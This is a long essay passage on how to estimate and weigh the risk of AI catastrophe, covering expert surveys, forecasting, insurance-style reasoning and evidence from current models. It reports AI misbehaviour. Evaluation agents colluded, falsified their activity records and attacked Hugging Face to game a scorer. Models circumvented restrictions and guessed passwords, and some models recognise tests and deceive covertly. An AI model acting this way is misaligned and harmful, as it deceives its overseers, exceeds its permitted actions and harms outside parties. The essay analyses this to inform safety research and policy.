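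This example shows that a good record can't help us choose between 1% and 1 in a million, but not that 1% is too high. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that it is, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that stating beliefs as probabilities lets us see who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful. The disagreement is over whether success at forecasting milestones is any evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable.

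### What the surveys found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, fully describes the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Leigh cites. Grace's organization, AI Impacts, ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them.

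In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022, AI experts and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events.

| Who answered | Event | Median | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | Mean 16.2% |
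| AI researchers, 2023 (661) | The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | Mean 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (655) | The same as the first, within 100 years | 5% | Mean 14.4% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same as the first | 10% | Mean 18.3% |
| Tournament, AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from near zero to 1% |

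The wording of the question affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the people who answered the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right.

The phrasing of a question affects forecasts of timing even more. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answer was 17 years away. When they instead named years and asked for the probability by each one, the answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

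Even a clear question can lead to a misleading report. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would later say that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after a reader complained, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to Insider.gr, a Greek site reporting a Bloomberg article. Such a disaster could leave over 7 billion survivors, and a permanent loss of control might kill hardly anyone, so answers to that question can't simply be added to the table.

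Estimates by individuals are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

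### Who answers, and whether they listen

Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience answered a slightly altered version of Grace's first question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who go to such events are presumably more worried about AI than most people.

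The same kind of selection could affect the surveys of researchers, since nine in ten didn't reply in 2024. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Of those who replied in 2024, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of the worst outcomes. Even if researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about 34% of all the researchers surveyed. If they were five times as likely, they would make up about 17%. Selection could move the median a long way, but it would have to be extreme to make this view rare.

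Expertise doesn't settle the matter either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about safety makes people worry more, or simply because people who already worry have more reason to read about it.

Discussion did little to close the gap in the tournament. The organizers paid participants for persuading others but reported that "few minds were changed". A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by whether experts think AI will soon far surpass people and whether they think people could then control it. Experts who don't think AI will soon far surpass people expect neither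 extinction nor a single country dominating the world, so an argument about how to control a superintelligence gives them no reason to raise their estimate of the risk.

Language models' estimates vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered Grace's question. The median estimate was 10%, and 90% of the estimates were between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates are poor evidence about the risk because the models learned from much of the same text, including articles about a 10% risk.

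### How a chain of premises multiplies

Some forecasters break the question into steps so that others can inspect their reasoning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the value of power.
2. There are strong incentives to build it.
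3. Building a version that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use.
4. Some of these systems seek power and do great damage.
5. This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for the six steps and got about 5%. A year later he had raised the total to more than 10%. A small change in each step is enough for this:

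| Typical probability of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 46% | 1% |
| 61% | 5% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 86% | 40% |

Nobody can reliably tell whether a step's probability is 61% or 68%, yet that difference at every step doubles the final estimate. Two careful people could disagree only moderately at each step and reach final probabilities that differ by a factor of forty. The steps still help because they show where two people disagree. Carlsmith called his estimate "highly-unstable" and cared more about laying out the argument than about the number.

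A forecaster who is unsure about each step also faces the problem that the average risk can be well above the risk in most cases. Suppose each of the six probabilities is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, independently of the others. The average for each step is 60%, so the average risk is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%. But the median risk is only 0.8%, the result when three of the steps are at 20%, and in 89% of cases the risk is 4% or less. Bates makes this kind of point with his own figures in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. His best estimate is 1.6%, and he thinks we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

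That is a useful description of the uncertainty, but an expected-value calculation needs the average. In the example, the 11% of cases with a high risk account for most of the expected loss, and someone who insured only against the typical case would ignore them.

The result of combining several people's estimates can depend heavily on the kind of average used. The simple average of 0.1% and 10% is about 5%, while their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%. Readers discussing *Dissolving AI Risk* disagreed about which should be the default. The simple average makes sense if one of the two forecasters is right and we can't tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are making rough guesses from the same evidence.

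### Policies that don't depend on the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor offer an alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. But they recognize that others expect an uncontrollable superintelligence and that evidence may not settle the dispute soon. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind those policies prove wrong.

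Their examples include research on AI risks, early warning systems, whistleblower protection, rules that require companies to disclose more, and more technical expertise in government. They call these "no regret" policies. The policies are part of a strategy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it can't predict.

Someone who accepts the insurance argument would also fund many of these measures first. In Grace's 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, even though they disagreed about the risk. So someone who rejects the probabilities can still support the cheapest safety work.

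But even a "no regret" policy costs money that could have gone to hospitals. A government choosing between a research budget of $10 million and one of $10 billion needs some idea of how likely the research is to be useful. One of the essay's recommendations also depends on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote open models, which anyone can download and run, although they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. That is a reasonable choice for people who think superintelligence is unlikely, but it could do harm if they are wrong.

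Their stronger argument is that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that a measure needs more justification if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Requiring a licence to build AI models may do all three. A research grant restricts nobody, so unreliable probabilities are a much weaker objection to it.

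They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Until then, 2% was the right figure to use, and it was a good reason to take more measurements. When a risk is speculative, the case is therefore stronger for research that could show whether the danger is real, and expensive measures are harder to justify if they could wait for the answer.

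### Doing nothing also relies on a probability

Carlsmith argues, in reply to people who distrust all long-range forecasts, that our actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future even if we never state a number. Suppose a government turns down a $10 billion programme that would remove a hundredth of the risk. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the programme breaks even if that hundredth amounts to 1.5 in 100,000, which means a total risk of 0.15%. If the government has no other objection, it is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not it gives an estimate.

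One reader made a similar complaint about Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident about what would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle about what a government may do, but it doesn't show what is likely to happen. *Radical Optionality* adds that uncertainty makes waiting tempting, although waiting has risks too.

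People who admit they don't know how large the risk is often act anyway. The International Business Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said of the risk in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but in the same interview called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives in expectation if they could lower the risk by 0.1%, though whether they could is the hardest part of the argument to establish.

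Unreliable estimates of the risk can also be too low. Researchers keep bringing forward the date by which they expect machines to outperform people at every task. The median forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If experts have underestimated the speed of progress, they may have underestimated the danger too.

The same surveys suggest that the expected date and the estimated risk are only loosely connected. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date became 12 years earlier, but the median risk stayed at 5%. On a separate question about the overall effects of such machines, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median risk doubled in the following round, although the date moved by only five years. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it doesn't by itself show that AI will be harder to control.

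### Whether a lower limit is enough

Defenders of the insurance argument can also say they don't need a precise figure. If every reasonable estimate is at least 1%, and 1% justifies the premium, it doesn't matter whether the true risk is 3% or 30%. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* similarly argued that risks of 2% and 17% call for much the same response.

The estimates in the table go lower than that, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. How much this matters depends on the size of the premium. If the superforecasters' median of 0.38% were spread evenly over the eight decades to 2100, the risk would be about 0.05% a decade, and the $10 billion programme would have to remove about 3% of that risk to break even. With the experts' median of 3%, it would have to remove about 0.4%. Either reduction is conceivable. Spending several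 per cent of GDP is harder to justify, because in the corrected version of Jones's model the optimal spending is zero unless the risk is above 2.4%.

A deeper problem is that the reply sets a minimum for the risk but not for how much safety work would reduce it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that even the starting point is unclear. For asteroids or carbon emissions, we can say what would happen if nobody tried to prevent the harm. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable, so we can't observe or easily imagine AI development without any safety work. A useful estimate has to compare two specific policies, such as the present one with and without an extra $10 billion.

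Philosophers and economists call a probability imprecise when the evidence supports only a range of values, and they have proposed several rules for deciding in such cases. Suppose the risk this decade is between 0.1% and 10%, and the $10 billion programme would remove between 0.1% and 1% of that risk. It would then reduce the risk by between 1 and 1,000 in a million, and it breaks even at 15 in a million. The table's last column allows for the possibility that the work achieves nothing.

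| Rule | Removes 0.1% to 1% of the risk | Removes 0% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only if it is worthwhile on every estimate | Don't pay | Don't pay |
| Choose the option whose worst expected result is better | Pay | Don't pay |
| Choose the option that could turn out to be the smaller mistake | Pay | Pay |
| Average the extreme cases, with equal weight for each | Pay | Pay |
| Allow any option that is best on some estimate | Either | Either |

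The lower-limit reply uses the first rule, which requires a reason to pay that is good on every estimate. The reply fails here because a risk reduction of 1 in a million is too small to justify paying. The rule also favours whatever we are already doing. If we instead required a reason not to pay that was good on every estimate, we would have to pay for safe design.

The second rule differs from the maximin rule that Sunstein criticized because it still uses probabilities. The worst expected result comes with a risk of 10%, whether or not the government pays. Removing even 0.1% of that risk lowers it by 100 in a million, so paying is better. If the work might achieve nothing, paying adds a cost and no benefit in the worst case.

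Under the third rule, the government compares the two mistakes it could make. Paying for useless work wastes the equivalent of 15 in a million, while refusing to pay for the best work gives up a net benefit of 985 in a million. Averaging gives a reduction of about 278 in a million, or 253 if the work might achieve nothing. But someone who thinks the range is all we know has no reason to weight the extremes equally.

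If the programme could also backfire and raise the risk by up to 1% of its current level, the third rule and the average both count against paying. Good evidence that safety work helps therefore strengthens the insurance argument more than a higher estimate of the danger does.

### Building estimates from scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the trouble is that analysts have not yet imagined many of the things that could go wrong. A drug regulator already knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often a new drug causes it. Nobody has a complete list of the harms from advanced AI whose probabilities we should estimate.

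They take their model from terrorism insurance. A US government programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Insurers have to estimate the property damage, lost business and injured workers' claims.

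For AI, one team would write detailed scenarios of this kind. Underwriters, the people who set prices for insurers, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process. Over time, they would identify events that no one had imagined before, and people could then at least argue about how likely those events are.

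The underlying mathematics comes from ordinary insurance. If *N* events happen in a period and they cause losses *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on, the total loss is

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ, with *n* = *N*.

If the size of the losses doesn't depend on the number of events, the expected total loss is the expected number of events multiplied by the average loss. Suppose a familiar kind of AI accident happens once in ten years and costs $1 billion. Based on that record, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If the teams add an attack that they expect once in 200 years at a cost of $400 billion, the expected loss rises to $2.1 billion a year, 95% of which an analyst who looked only at the past would have missed.

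Vivid stories can also mislead, because a detailed scenario often seems more likely than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to work independently of the scenario writers, which they expect to limit both excessive pessimism and complacency.

Underwriters would still have to use judgment to decide whether an attack happens once in 200 years or once in 20,000, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to them too. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty. The method is also better suited to disasters after which someone can still file a claim than to extinction or a permanent loss of control. But it does make the reasons for an estimate public, and it could help show how much a safety measure reduces risk, which surveys of overall risk don't measure. The scenarios are meant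 to describe what might have prevented each disaster, so underwriters could estimate the probability of the same scenario with and without a particular safety measure. The difference would be an estimate of the risk reduction.

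## What the behaviour of current AI shows about the risk and about safety work

Researchers can test an AI model before and after safety training, although they cannot observe the same catastrophe with and without a safety measure. Since early 2025 they have also learned a good deal about what current models prefer and how they behave when a task goes badly. This evidence is relevant to the remaining risk and to how much safety work reduces it, but both depend largely on systems that nobody has built yet.

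### What models prefer

People who believe in alignment by default expect a language model to absorb human values from human writing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined what values 23 models had absorbed. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two events at a time and asked which it would prefer. They asked each question in both orders, because a model that always picks the first option has no real preference.

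If a model's choices are consistent, each outcome can have a score, called a utility, such that the model chooses the outcome with the higher score. Real choices vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers gave each outcome *x* an average score *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

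where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero into a probability of 50%. If both variances are ½ and *x* scores one point more than *y*, the model chooses *x* about 84% of the time.

The choices of more capable models fitted this formula better. The chance of a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences to one another, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text.

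Models seem to pick up something like values from their training, including some that their makers would reject. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences. More reassuringly, larger models tended to choose against outcomes that gave AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions.

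The exchange rate between lives is less solid than it sounds. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the score of *N* lives with the curve *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is

*N* = *e*^((*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵤ)/*a*),

where *b*ⱼ and *b*ᵤ are the values of *b* for Japan and the United States. With a gap of 2.3 between them and *a* equal to 1, the rate is about 10 to 1. With the same gap and *a* equal to ½, it is about 100 to 1. A model can therefore appear extremely biased partly because it pays little attention to the number of lives.

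These are also answers to a questionnaire, and a model may never act on them. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. They also found that training can change a model's values. When they retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in scenarios outside the training. The study is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training reliably produces the values developers want, but it doesn't show that the unwanted values are dangerous.

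### Bad behaviour that spreads

Training can also change a model's values by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on code with security flaws. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a safety test made up of such requests might not have revealed the change.

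Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and a very small adjustment to a model's weights could cause it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training damages a model's answers to some questions much more than others. They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well without becoming misaligned elsewhere, but found no strong examples. However, a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might therefore be able to predict some of these failures before training.

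These experiments count against the idea that good behaviour, once trained, is secure. No company would choose to train a product on bad medical advice, but such advice might get into the training data by mistake. If bad habits spread from one area to another, good ones may too, which could work in our favour. The experiments show that researchers can easily cause misalignment on purpose, but not how often it arises in ordinary training, so we can't use them to estimate a probability for the insurance test.

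### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym to test AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the problems were impossible to solve because of a mistake. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

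Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined why the agents behaved this way. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on impossible tasks. One agent organized much of the effort by giving others hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the rest.

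Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Some agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. At least one judged it malicious and refused.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The data they had was missing some of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

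### Rare failures or a lack of restraint

The share of agents that joined the attack looks small or large depending on which agents we count. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a low reading of "tens of thousands", 3.5% joined. But of the 1,200 agents that found the others, 58% joined. These figures suggest that most agents behave well, but that many stop doing so when they can't succeed honestly and other agents are cheating.

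The higher figure exaggerates the general tendency, because the agents that found one another were usually those already looking for a way to cheat. Breaking into software was also part of their assigned task. An optimist can argue that the agents were too eager to pass a test and had no wish to harm anyone, and that better tasks and stronger barriers would have prevented the attack.

That reply explains the agents' motives but does less to remove the worry. The theoretical case for catastrophe requires only that an AI take harmful steps towards some other goal, and these agents tried to deceive their overseers and attacked an outside company to get better test scores. Thorstad found it reassuring that GPT-4o refused to harm people when he asked it to imagine curing cancer. The attack is evidence of what systems do rather than what they say they would do, although the agents were ignoring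 the limits of a task, not weighing human lives.

The attack on Hugging Face also counts against the view, common among optimists in 2025, that models misbehave mainly when their instructions hint that they should, because OpenAI had not hinted that its agents should attack the company. But the attack doesn't show that a more capable system would try to take control from people. The 700 agents also shared a few underlying models, so their behaviour is weaker evidence than 700 independent cases would be.

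### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating

Anthropic regularly publishes assessments of the risk from misalignment in its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model tried to get around restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs the company monitored. In one case, an unfinished version of the model was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. In all these cases, the model was trying to finish a user's task, and the company found no malicious acts or attempts to evade oversight in its monitoring. Anthropic doesn't consider occasional actions of this kind a sign of significant risk.

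Even a rate of 0.01% can mean many incidents. If a company's models produced 10 million outputs a day, that rate would produce 1,000 incidents a day. How much this matters depends on what the worst of them could lead to.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the higher rating.

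| Date | Model | Rated risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, "but not completely negligible" |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| September 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

Yet *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's own automated behaviour audit, which covered thousands of simulated scenarios. It was also much less likely than recent models to act outside the boundaries it had been given. Anthropic had widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

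Test scores can improve while the risk rating rises, because the rating has to allow for problems that the tests miss. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats known misalignment separately from misalignment that the company might not have found. The limits it lists for its assessment include that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

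A good test result should reassure us less if dangerous systems are also likely to get it. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and 99% of safe systems pass a test. If 90% of dangerous systems would also pass, because they recognize the test and behave well during it, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 0.91%. If 10% of dangerous systems would pass, it lowers the chance to about 0.10%. The Opus 5 card reports that the model showed elevated awareness of being tested, though less than some other recent models. Anthropic tried to reduce the problem by using real code and realistic working environments, and thinks this awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions.

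An optimist can fairly cite these ratings as evidence that present models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the ratings can't supply the figure for remaining risk in the insurance test, because they aren't numerical and cover only one company's current models with its existing safeguards. They are also largely the company's judgment of itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside check done for METR, but its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, although it made no redactions.

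### Training models not to deceive

The clearest measurement of whether safety work changes behaviour comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. They measured it by counting covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

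Researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles required the models not to deceive anyone, to report violations, and to refuse and ask for help if they couldn't comply. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Other researchers had built these tests independently, so that the models couldn't succeed merely by repeating what they had learned in training.

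| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations like those in ordinary use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar tests. Deception in the more ordinary conversations, such as claiming to have fixed a user's code without doing so, fell by just over half. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two improvements aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also doesn't fully understand why the second was smaller.

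Models may have improved partly because they learned to recognize tests. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they inserted such remarks. The training also made models more aware that they were being tested, so part of the improvement might disappear in real use.

In principle, this effect could account for the whole result. Suppose that o3 would act covertly 20% of the time when it didn't recognize a test, and never when it did. If it recognized 35% of the tests before training, its measured rate would be 0.2 × 0.65 = 13%. If it recognized 98% after training, the rate would be 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%. These figures would match OpenAI's, but the model would behave just as badly in real use as before. The actual effect is probably smaller, since deception also fell in the ordinary conversations, but we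 can't tell from the published rates alone how much of the improvement is real.

The training might also have taught models to hide their deception better. OpenAI acknowledges that from the outside, a model that has stopped scheming looks the same as one that conceals it well. The researchers tried to tell the two apart by reading the models' reasoning, which works only as long as that reasoning is readable and honest. OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained after the training.

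### Automated safety research

Safety research may also be getting cheaper, because AI can now do some of it. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton presented an AI agent that reduced several failures in language models with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems to fix in smaller models, including deception, seeking power, flattering users and gaming a reward.

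Five automated researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour at a time and shared their results. Their score was the fraction of the possible improvement they achieved. For example, if a model starts out honest 60% of the time, a method that closes 85% of the gap to 100% makes it honest 94% of the time. The score combined several tests with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every test to score above zero. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

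The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human method on all seven. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

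The comparison is biased towards the automated researchers, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. But the automated researchers cost far less. Each uses about $4 of computing an hour, while the humans earned $150. Running five automated researchers for 48 hours costs about $960, not counting the chips that train the model. If such work is useful against catastrophe, the premium for it could be very small.

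But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because tests for them already existed. The original target models had roughly 2 billion to 7 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable systems have, although further runs succeeded on models with 32 billion and 72 billion. Methods that improved results on only one test didn't carry over to others, so the result depended on having several good tests. Nobody has a comparable set of tests for a system that behaves well until it can safely take control. An automated researcher working on that problem could also make mistakes that people fail to notice.

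### From fixed failures to a lower risk of catastrophe

A thirtyfold fall in covert actions may reduce the risk of catastrophe by much less than thirtyfold. Suppose, for illustration, that a future system has 1,000 independent opportunities to deceive people, and that a single deception would cause a catastrophe. If the chance of deception is 13% each time, catastrophe is virtually certain. If it is 0.4%, the chance of at least one deception is still 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%.

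Fixing the failures that we observe also leaves the others in place. Let *s* be the share of the catastrophe risk that comes from failures our tests can reveal, and *f* the fraction of that share which the work removes. Let *h* be any risk that the work adds, for example by teaching models to hide their aims. The risk reduction is

*p*₀ − *p*₁ = *p*₀ × *s* × *f* − *h*.

If the total risk *p*₀ is 1%, the work removes 97% of the visible part and *h* is zero, the result depends almost entirely on *s*:

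| Share of the risk that tests can reveal | Risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.485 |
| 5% | 0.0485 |
| 0.1% | 0.00097 |

Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion programme must reduce the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points to break even, so it would be worthwhile in the first two cases but not the third. This helps the insurance argument because the visible failures would need to account for only about 0.15% of the total risk. However, if they accounted for 0.2%, an added risk of 1 in 50,000 would cancel the benefit. Also, only improvements that companies wouldn't have made anyway count as benefits of the programme, and companies have commercial reasons to fix failures that customers notice.

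The experiments described here show that models' behaviour responds to training, which makes it hard to argue that safety work can achieve nothing. However, none of them measures *s*, *h* or the effectiveness term in Jones's model.

### Better evidence

Researchers can learn about hidden failures by creating them deliberately. One team could give a model a flaw, perhaps through the kind of narrow training that causes emergent misalignment, and ask a second team to make the model safe without telling them what the flaw is. If the second team's method removed 60 of 100 such flaws, made no difference to 30 and taught the model to conceal 10, we would know roughly how the method affects problems nobody has noticed. Anthropic's August risk report already uses the company's experience with deliberately harmful training as part of its case that serious hidden misalignment is unlikely. The main weakness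 is that flaws people design may be easier to find than flaws that arise naturally.

Realistic comparisons would help with the problem of models recognizing tests. Researchers could take two copies of a model, apply a safety method to one, and give both the same long and sometimes impossible tasks in an environment they can't distinguish from real work. Repeating this with each new generation would show whether the method becomes less effective as models grow more capable. If it does, success on today's models is weak evidence that the method would work on systems that could cause a catastrophe.

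Real incidents can provide evidence too, if investigators find out what caused them. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the bad behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. A developer that only blocks the route the agents used may prevent a repeat of that attack but leave the agents just as likely to attempt others.

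Evidence of this kind could change the probability of one step in an argument such as Carlsmith's. Suppose his six steps together imply a 5% risk, and we conclude from good experiments that a safety method lowers the probability of the serious power-seeking step by a tenth. If the other steps stay the same, the total risk falls to 4.5%. That reduction of half a percentage point is more than 300 times the reduction needed for the $10 billion programme to break even. People could still dispute whether results from present models justify the change, but they would be disagreeing about the effect of a particular method, which they could test with further experiments.

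## What caution costs, and how it can backfire

AI companies can keep working while researchers look for better safety methods, but some safety measures reduce risk by making everyone wait. The premium for research is mostly money and talented people's time, while the premium for a delay also includes whatever good AI would have done in the meantime. Evidence that justifies spending on research may therefore be far too weak to justify a delay. Lashkari points out that Jones has studied both decisions, examining how much to spend on safety in one paper and how intensively to use AI in an earlier one.

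### Deaths during a year's delay

According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year. Suppose a superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, and a one-year delay postpones its benefits by exactly a year. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 62 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.78 percentage points.

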